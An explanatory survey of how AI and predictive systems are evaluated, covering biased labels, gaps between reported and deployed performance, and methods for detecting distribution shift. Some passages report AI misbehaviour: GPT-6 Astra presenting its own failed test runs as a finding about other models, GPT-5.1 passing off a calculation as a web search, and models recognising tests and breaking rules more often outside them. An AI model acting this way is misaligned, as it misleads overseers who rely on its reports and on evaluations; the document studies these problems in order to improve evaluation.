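Comparing judges doesn't help with defendants whom every judge jails, such as any whom the law makes ineligible for bail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections for selection need every case to have a reasonable chance of getting a label. It proposes treating consistent human decisions as labels where the consistency seems to come from expertise. That would supply the missing labels, but if the judges share a mistaken belief, the evaluation will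 score an algorithm higher for repeating it.

Even observed outcomes may not show what would happen under another policy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that defendants who have paid bail have a financial reason to return to court. Their attendance is weak evidence of how they would behave if a court released them without payment.

Newer methods are meant to make the assumptions explicit. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that refines the usual rules of thumb and applies new estimators to a criminal justice case. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) calculates bounds on a system's performance instead of a single figure. Lenders can address the problem more directly by approving a small random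 share of the applicants they would normally reject, though some of those loans will go bad.

### Labels that stand in for something else

Even when an outcome is recorded for everyone, it may not be the outcome of interest. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record who was arrested or convicted. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and the police catch three quarters of the offenders in one and half of those in the other. Rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. An algorithm that predicts exactly these rates looks perfectly accurate when tested against rearrest data, but anyone who reads its predictions as reoffending rates will wrongly conclude that the neighbourhoods differ.

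*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) therefore examines how different the errors in arrest records would have to be to overturn a finding about racial bias, and applies the analysis to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Giving an algorithm more information does not solve this problem. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) challenges the common view that developers should use all the data they have. In the example above, adding a person's address improves the prediction of arrest but worsens the prediction of crime.

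The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that selected US patients for extra care, examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The extra care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm scored patients by their predicted future medical costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

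At the algorithm's threshold for automatically identifying patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against cost, its own label, would have revealed little wrong.

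A larger test would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose two groups have the same health needs, but patients cost an average of $10,000 a year in the first group and $8,000 in the second. An algorithm predicts both averages correctly. If individual costs in the second group have a standard deviation of $16,000, a test on 1,000 of its patients estimates their average cost to within about $1,000, and a test on 100,000 estimates it to within about $100. Both tests would support the prediction of $8,000, and neither would reveal that using cost to measure need understates the second group's needs by a fifth.

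Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with other measures of health, including chronic conditions and laboratory results. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that some outside measure is necessary because observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. The outside measure can also be biased. A count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed ones, which are probably more common among patients with less access to care, so the true gap in health may have been larger than one condition.

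*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, also gives cost as an example of a stand-in for need. It recommends that dataset creators document how they chose their labels and which ones have a high risk of bias. This documentation makes the substitution easier to spot, but it doesn't measure how much harm the substitution does.

### Reference standards based on expert opinion

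Often no definitive test exists, so the label is a doctor's judgement. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, regard this as perhaps the most basic flaw in medical AI. They note that specialists often disagree about the same scan or tissue sample, and that even laboratory results vary with how staff handle the sample.

Experts' errors distort a score as wrong answer keys do, but they can distort sensitivity much more when a disease is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a panel of experts diagnoses it in 90 of them and in 45 healthy people. A system that makes no mistakes agrees with only 90 of the panel's 135 diagnoses, so its measured sensitivity is 67%, even though the panel is wrong about only 55 of the 1,000 patients. A system trained on the panel's earlier diagnoses may score higher by repeating the panel's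 mistakes.

Cabitza and colleagues recommend using several experts, and post-mortem diagnoses where they exist. Using several experts reduces the effect of individual slips, but not of errors they all share. The experts also need to work without seeing the result of the test under study. Lijmer and colleagues found that odds ratios were 1.3 times as high when experts could see it, though the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 1.9.

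The effect of relying on an expert panel is hard to predict. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* (Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues, 2024) examined studies of tests for blood clots and related disorders. In studies where experts decided the final diagnosis, the measured sensitivity of ultrasound was 9.6 points lower than in other studies. For other kinds of imaging, sensitivity was higher but specificity was 11.8 points lower. The studies covered different tests and patients, and nobody knows the true accuracy of each test, so these differences can't be attributed to the experts alone.

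### How studies of medical AI choose and report their cases

Many studies of medical AI don't report enough for readers to judge how the researchers chose their patients. In *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Classifying Molecular Markers in Adult-Type Gliomas* (2026), a review of systems that read images of brain tumour tissue, only 5 of 22 studies gave enough detail to confirm that they had selected patients consecutively or at random. The reviewers rated only 2 of the 22 at low risk of bias in how they selected participants.

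Studies in other fields were rated better on patient selection. In *Application of artificial intelligence in non-invasive cardiovascular imaging for coronary artery disease* (2025), the risk of bias from selection was low in three of nine studies and unclear in the other six. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rated about half its studies as low risk, and *Deep learning-based breast cancer diagnosis in breast MRI* (2025) rated 75% of 40 studies as low risk. Different reviewers made these judgements, so some of the variation may reflect how strict they were. An "unclear" rating means only that the report left out the information, so the researchers may still have chosen their patients well.

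*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (2024) reported that 99 of 100 papers had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias or doubts about whether the results applied to practice. This figure is less useful than it looks because it counts a paper with one missing detail the same as one that tested its system only on the easiest cases.

STARD-AI is a checklist meant to improve the reporting of diagnostic AI studies. In *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier checklist and added or modified 18 items after consulting more than 240 people. The checklist covers whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, who labelled the data, how severe the disease was, and whether the mix of cases matches the one expected in use. These items address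 most of the biases above, but researchers can complete them all honestly and still have a badly chosen sample. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) also cautions that the checklist's length may discourage researchers from using it.

Reviewers use different tools to judge a study's design, and not just its reporting. QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, has reviewers define the ideal trial for their question and then compare each accuracy estimate with it, according to the University of Bristol. They assess the participants, the test, how researchers determined who had the disease, and the analysis. PROBAST+AI does a similar job for models that predict an outcome, according to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*. A version of QUADAS for AI was still in development according to *Evaluation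 Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), although the reviews of breast screening and prostate cancer had already reported ratings under its name.

Readers cannot tell from a poor rating how far to adjust a study's results, or in which direction. Boschetti and colleagues compared the ratings of 308 studies of clot tests with the accuracy each study had reported. Among laboratory tests, studies with a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection reported sensitivity 7.6 percentage points lower and specificity 16.3 points higher than the rest. After adjusting for which review each study came from and for its other ratings, they found that the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with poor patient selection was 0.74 times that in other studies, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.51. Poor patient selection could therefore make tests look much less accurate than they are, moderately more accurate or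 no different.

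## Deployed systems compared with their reported performance

Once a system is in use, researchers can compare its reported performance with its results in practice. The two measurements usually differ in more than one way. The second may come from different patients, a different definition of success or a different way of counting, so part of a gap may not reflect how well the system works.

### Epic's sepsis model

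Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and 12% of its alerts were right (its positive predictive value). *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites these last two figures as a reason to validate such tools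 before hospitals adopt them widely.

Some of the gap depends on what the researchers counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* distinguishes validations that judge each patient once, for example by the highest score during the stay, from those that judge every score separately. Wong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.63 by counting each stay once. When they tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.76, which reaches the bottom of Epic's range. Long, uneventful stays contribute many low scores to the second calculation, and nearly all of them are correct.

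Epic also defined sepsis differently. It used billing records, which reflect what doctors diagnosed and treated, while the Michigan team used the CDC's surveillance criteria, or a recorded diagnosis accompanied by specific clinical signs. A model trained on billing records learns partly to predict what doctors will do, and its alerts can count as correct even when they arrive after doctors have already acted. Epic tested its model against labels that were wrong in a consistent direction, and had trained it on labels of the same kind.

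A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), measured how much the late alerts matter. The AUC was 0.62 when the study counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When it also excluded predictions made after doctors had started to suspect sepsis, which is the relevant test for an early warning, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Most of the model's apparent skill at that hospital therefore came from patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

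Distribution shift probably contributed too, since Epic had developed the model on data from three other health systems. Its effect is hard to isolate because the definition and the counting changed at the same time. The rarity of sepsis can explain a low positive predictive value, but by itself it would not change the AUC or sensitivity.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and is trained on each hospital's own data, whereas the first version used the same coefficients everywhere. These changes address the labels and the shift between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These are much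 higher than the first version's AUC at Michigan, but performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff still received many false alarms because so few patients have sepsis.

Other Epic tools have also performed worse than reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies of five Epic tools, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments, and found that performance was lower and much more variable than Epic reported.

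### The alert that COVID-19 disrupted

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert because it was raising too many spurious alarms. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), who describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame the pandemic. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a later review, attributes the failure to changing patient demographics, which is only part of the explanation. Because of Covid-19, a feverish patient had also become much more likely to have a viral infection than bacterial sepsis. Demographic change alone would be covariate shift, while the change in what a fever indicated is closer to concept shift.

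*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. Hospitals had far fewer patients by then, and those who stayed away were probably less ill. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the increase came from about 400 more patients setting off alerts each day.

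These counts show that the workload changed within weeks, without any change to the software. Even a flawless validation from 2019 could have given a hospital the wrong idea of what to expect in April 2020. The counts do not show how many of the alerts were false. Severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, and some of the extra patients needed urgent attention.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

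Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and doctors screen for the damage by examining photographs of the eye. Google's system for reading these photographs had reached a sensitivity and specificity above 90% in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses were observed using it in 11 Thai clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Many clinics took photographs in rooms that staff could not darken, and the images came out dim or blurred.

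Patients whose images failed this check had to see a specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital, even if their eyes looked healthy to the nurse. Whether the system's accuracy fell therefore depends on how an evaluator counts these patients. Suppose the system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on images it can grade, and rejects 21% of patients whether or not they have the disease. Leaving out the rejected patients keeps both figures at 90%. Counting each rejection as a referral raises sensitivity to 92% and lowers specificity to 71%, because nearly three in ten healthy patients are sent to a specialist. The underlying problem is a distribution shift in image quality, but a study that dropped the ungradable images without reporting it would hide that problem through selection bias.

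On images the system could read, its performance seems to have held up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who read the images had a similar specificity but a sensitivity of 84.8%. Because the study was prospective and took place in working clinics, with the kind of patients the system was meant for, it is much stronger evidence than another retrospective test.

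One selection effect may remain. Beede and colleagues found that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study, because a referral could mean a long and unnecessary journey. The absence of these patients would hardly change the measured accuracy if they differed from the others mainly in how far they lived from a hospital, but would inflate it if they were also older, with cloudier lenses and worse photographs.

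### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would accept

For language models, the closest such comparison is in programming. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of people who maintain the software. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 code changes that five models had written for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

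The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model whose code did as well as the human code would score 100%. Before this adjustment, the share of attempts that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would accept. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough for maintainers to accept.

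Dividing by 0.68 is the usual correction for an imperfect grader, assuming that maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. METR's two gaps imply that maintainers approved about 40% of the changes that had passed the tests, which the division raises to 58%. If they also approved one bad change in ten, the corrected figure would be 51%. The 68% comes from only 47 reviews, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's standard error leaves this out. Including it would mean the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

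Wrong grading explains only some of the rejections. In some rejected changes, the code did not fix the reported problem or broke something else, so the tests had passed wrong solutions. In others, the code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were not meant to detect those faults, which should not affect a score that counts working solutions. They make the score an overestimate only if a reader takes it to mean the share of problems a model can resolve without further human work.

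The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and the models had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally revises the code after comments. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style failures. The maintainers also reviewed code that the tests had rejected on 27 of the tasks, and found a valid solution on only one. That rate is far below Aggarwal and Hu's estimate for overly strict tests, but with only 27 tasks the true rate could be nearly 20%.

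METR's earlier comparison, from 2025, also found a gap, on much larger changes that averaged more than 500 lines of code, compared with 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but METR's own reviewers judged that none of the changes they examined could be merged as it stood. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. In the later study, the models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' approval, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had led the field at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

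### Chatbots with and without patients

A chatbot's user may reach the wrong answer even when the chatbot can produce the right one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source the person liked, such as a search engine.

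| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question, and they did worse at naming the condition. The models' medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at some point in roughly 70% of the conversations. About 25 of the 60 points lost on naming the condition were therefore lost because the chatbot, working from what the person told it, never mentioned a relevant one. Another 35 or so were lost between the chatbot's reply and the person's final answer. People often left out symptoms, and when a chatbot lists several possibilities, the user has to pick the right one.

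The loss that occurs when users describe the case to the chatbot is a distribution shift, because chatbots tested alone received the full description written by doctors, while chatbots in use received a layperson's partial account of it. The loss that occurs when users interpret the chatbot's answer doesn't fit any of the three biases. One column measures what a model writes and the other measures what a person concludes after reading it, so correcting a medical exam's questions, answer key or sampling could not turn one measurement into the other.

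Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried the cheaper method of having another language model play the patient. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* notes that neither the simulated patients nor the benchmark scores predicted how badly real people would do. But the participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain may describe it better or worse than someone reading about it. The three models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current ones.

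### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work as well as on benchmarks. In its October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. Epoch's staff graded the work to the standard they would apply to a colleague's. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November.

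| | Epoch's benchmark index | Share of the work standard met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In October the index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead, although the two models did equally well at Epoch's work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) later reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record. Six days after that, in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a 17-point difference between two models that nearly tied on the index. None of the six models in that round met the full standard on any task.

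Chance might account for part of the 17 points. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on 11 tasks is 13 points, and with a standard deviation of 30 it is 20. A shift in the kind of task may also explain part of the gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgement. Benchmarks contain mostly well-defined work because it is easier to grade. Two models with equal scores on such work can differ widely on tasks that call for judgement, and the index would not show the difference.

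In the October round, GPT-6 Astra set too low an output limit while testing some other models, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only the report's writing and arithmetic could have passed it.

Epoch's test also has a selection effect. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try. That makes sense for a test meant to track what models can't yet do, but it means the remaining tasks are ones that models fail, much as in Humanity's Last Exam. This choice partly explains why no model met the standard on any task. It also means that the average score doesn't estimate how much of Epoch's work a model could take over. The score would be a poor estimate even without this selection, because a report that meets 65% of the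 requirements still goes back for revision.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a stricter measure on paid freelance projects, where evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional's work on 2.5% of projects, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Even tests on real projects differ from actual use. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas a large part of most jobs is working out what the task is.

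### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model might behave differently in a test than in real use, even if the requests were the same. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Tests often contain clues such as tidy instructions, invented company names or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave, and models' training data includes a lot of writing about AI evaluation.

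Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. It probably changes little on a school arithmetic problem, but it matters more when the test measures whether a model will break a rule or deceive somebody. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the cases it believes are tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises 80% of test cases as tests, the measured rate is 1.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the rate in deployment is 4.8%, more than two and a half times as high. An evaluator could correct for this by giving more weight to the test cases that the model mistook for real requests, but would first have to identify them. The model's written output is an incomplete guide, because the model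 may suspect a test without saying so.

### Evaluations built from real traffic

Building tests from real user requests should reduce the shift, and makes a test harder for models to recognise. OpenAI described one such method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and an automatic grader checks the replies for misbehaviour. Models called these conversations tests about as rarely as they did in ordinary use, and much less often than in purpose-built tests. The method also revealed a fault that nobody had thought to test for, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and presented the result as if it had searched for it.

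The replayed conversations developed in response to the older model's replies, so people might have asked the new model something else. Grading is also harder than in an exam because real requests have no answer key. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the conversations are private.

Public versions use conversations that people have agreed to share. WildBench (Lin et al., 2024) has 1,024 tasks selected from more than a million chatbot conversations. Its scores for leading models had a 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena's, which is good evidence that it reproduces the Arena's ranking. The Arena also relies on volunteers, so the correlation is weaker evidence of how models perform for paying customers. WildBench also excludes requests that models rated as easy, which alone would make its scores a poor estimate of how often ordinary requests succeed.

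Companies with private data can model test tasks on real requests without copying them. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* says that its benchmark draws on workflow patterns from a platform that runs more than 2 billion AI tasks a month. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each of more than 600 unpublished tasks starts a small simulated company, and the grader checks only the records the agent leaves behind, not what it says. In human resources, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 43.3%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 39.2%. Each of the six areas has only about a hundred tasks, so a four-point lead could easily be due to chance. The success rate at Zapier's customers could also differ from 43%, depending on how closely the simulated companies resemble them, which Zapier's figures don't show.

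### Why gaps in use are hard to interpret

The published cases probably make large gaps look more common than they are, because a hospital that finds a tool working as advertised has little reason to publish. Suppose that 20 of 100 hospitals see a large gap and half of them publish, while only one in ten of the other 80 does. Ten of the 18 published studies, or 56%, would then report a large gap, compared with 20% of all the hospitals. Some published results do match the developer's. Outside validations of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, found AUCs as high as 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. But nobody knows how many hospitals checked the model and did not publish, and *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* notes that most such models have been tested only on past data.

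Outcomes recorded in use are often less reliable than a benchmark's answer key. Maintainers turned down almost a third of the human-written code that their own projects had accepted. *Transforming sepsis management* lists the definition of a sepsis case among the factors that strongly influence measured performance, so two hospitals with the same patients and model could report different accuracy if they defined sepsis differently. A gap between reported performance and performance measured in use may come from errors in either figure.

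A tool that people act on also changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and a model flags 60 of them along with 140 others. Its sensitivity is 60%, and 30% of its alerts are correct. If doctors respond quickly and prevent sepsis in 20 of the 60, the records show only 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity then appears to be 50%, and only 20% of its alerts appear correct. The more cases doctors prevent by acting on the alerts, the worse the model appears to perform. Alerts can also make the model appear to perform better, by prompting tests that find mild cases nobody would otherwise have recorded.

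Measuring patients' health directly avoids this problem but reintroduces selection bias. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Early treatment may explain some of that difference, but clinicians choose which alerts to act on and may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat. Separating these explanations would require assigning alerts to patients or wards at random, as the chatbot trial did with chatbots.

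## Methods for detecting distribution shift

The most reliable way to measure a system's performance in use is to grade a random sample of live cases, but this can be slow or expensive. A lender, for example, may not learn that a borrower has defaulted until months after approving the loan. Live inputs are available immediately, so most methods for detecting shift start from them. A method that uses fewer graded cases requires stronger assumptions about how live cases differ from test cases.

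### Comparing test inputs with live inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time, such as the length of a request. For every length, the evaluator calculates the share of test requests and the share of live requests that are that length or shorter, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. This gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 6 percentage points with 1,000 requests in each set, or 19 points with 100 in each.

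An image has thousands of pixels, too many to test one by one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. The best method used the probabilities that the model under test already gives to each class. With ten classes, the evaluator runs ten tests, one per class, and reports a shift if any of them is significant at 0.5%, which keeps the overall false alarm rate to 5% or less.

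Another approach is to train a classifier to tell test data from live data. The evaluator trains it on half of each set and tests it on the other half. If the two sets have the same distribution, the classifier will do no better than chance on average. With 1,000 held-out cases, half from each set, an accuracy of 54% would be significant, since chance alone produces a result that far from 50% only about 1% of the time, but the same accuracy on 100 cases would not be significant.

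Rabanser and colleagues altered images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways and counted how often each method detected the change.

| Shift and method | 100 live images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten shifts, model's own outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| All ten shifts, trained classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom, model's own outputs | 67% | 90% | 100% |
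| Fewer images of one class, model's own outputs | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight noise, model's own outputs | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The classifier needs more data because it has to learn the difference from scratch. But it can identify the live cases that least resemble the test data, which helps an evaluator see what has changed.

### Harmless shifts and undetected ones

A significant result shows that the inputs differ, but the model may handle the new ones equally well. In one experiment, the test photographs showed objects from one side and the live photographs showed them from the other. The tests easily detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They even detected a harmless shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes slant a little differently. Such results are more common with larger samples, and with a million requests in each set, a gap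 of 0.2 points is significant.

A harmful shift can also escape detection because there are too few live cases, or because the evaluator has reduced each case to numbers that leave out the change. If the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, as after a change in tax law, comparing inputs cannot reveal the shift.

The choice of performance measure can also hide a problem. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) depends only on the order of a model's scores. If every patient's risk score halves at a new hospital, the AUROC stays the same, but an alert set to go off at 0.5 will miss many patients it would have caught before. A two-sample test comparing the scores from the two hospitals would detect the change.

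Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling only the live cases that the classifier ranks as most unusual. In their experiments, this meant labelling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred cases. The method works well as a warning, but accuracy on these cases will often underestimate live accuracy, because they are selected for being unusual and tend to be the hardest.

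### Importance weighting

Reweighting the easy and hard requests, as described earlier, is a simple case of importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000. Each test item's weight is its kind's share of use divided by that kind's share of the test. Easy requests made up 80% of that test but 50% of use, so an easy item gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a hard one gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The assistant got 760 of the 800 easy items right and 120 of the 200 hard ones, so the weighted score is (760 × 0.625 + 120 × 2.5) / 1,000, or 77.5%.

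When cases differ in too many ways to sort into categories, a classifier trained to tell test data from live data can provide the weights. If trained on equal numbers of each, it would assign a hard request a 5/7 probability of being live and a 2/7 probability of coming from the test. Dividing the first by the second gives a weight of 2.5 again.

Large weights make the result imprecise. Dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights gives roughly the number of equally weighted items that would be as precise. In the example, this is 640 out of 1,000. If only 1% of the test items had been hard, each of those ten would have a weight of 50. The whole test would then be as precise as about 40 equally weighted items, and the margin of error on the weighted score would be about 15 points.

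Importance weighting assumes that the test contains every kind of live case, and that the right answers for a given kind of case have not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the second assumption fails, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, more of the customers were inactive, and in another, a fault in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for a random half of the customers, regardless of their real activity.

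They compared importance weighting with optimal transport. Optimal transport assumes that people have stayed the same and only the records have changed. It pairs each live record with a labelled test record and gives the live record the same label. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departing customers the model flagged with the share of its warnings that were correct.

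| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held and worse than making no correction when it didn't. Importance weighting failed on the faulty records because it treated active customers with missing data as inactive customers, who leave more often. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in the labelled test data and then weighting for changes in the customers. This generally improved the estimates, but engineers can do it only for faults that their monitoring has identified.

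An evaluator without live data can still check how sensitive a score is to the mix of questions. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) sorted the questions in 19 language-model benchmarks into groups and removed near-duplicates from groups that were too large. Scores changed little on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Anyone using PubMedQA therefore has more reason to find out what mix of questions to expect.

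### Estimating label shift from the confusion matrix

In label shift, only the frequency of each class changes. Lipton and colleagues showed in 2018 that an evaluator can then estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions and its confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for cases that truly belong to each class.

The earlier system flags 90% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it, and half the patients in its test were ill. Suppose it flags 23.5% of the patients at a clinic. If p is the share of them who are ill, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.235, so p is 5%. The same algebra corrects a model judge's errors. With more classes, it becomes a set of simultaneous equations, one for each class. The evaluator can then estimate the system's accuracy at the clinic, without diagnosing anyone there, by giving ill patients in the test a weight of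 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and healthy ones a weight of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The estimated accuracy is 80.5%.

The equations have a usable solution only if the model's predictions differ enough between classes. If the model flagged 55% of ill patients and 50% of healthy ones, a one-point error in the observed percentage of patients flagged would change the estimated share of ill patients by 20 points.

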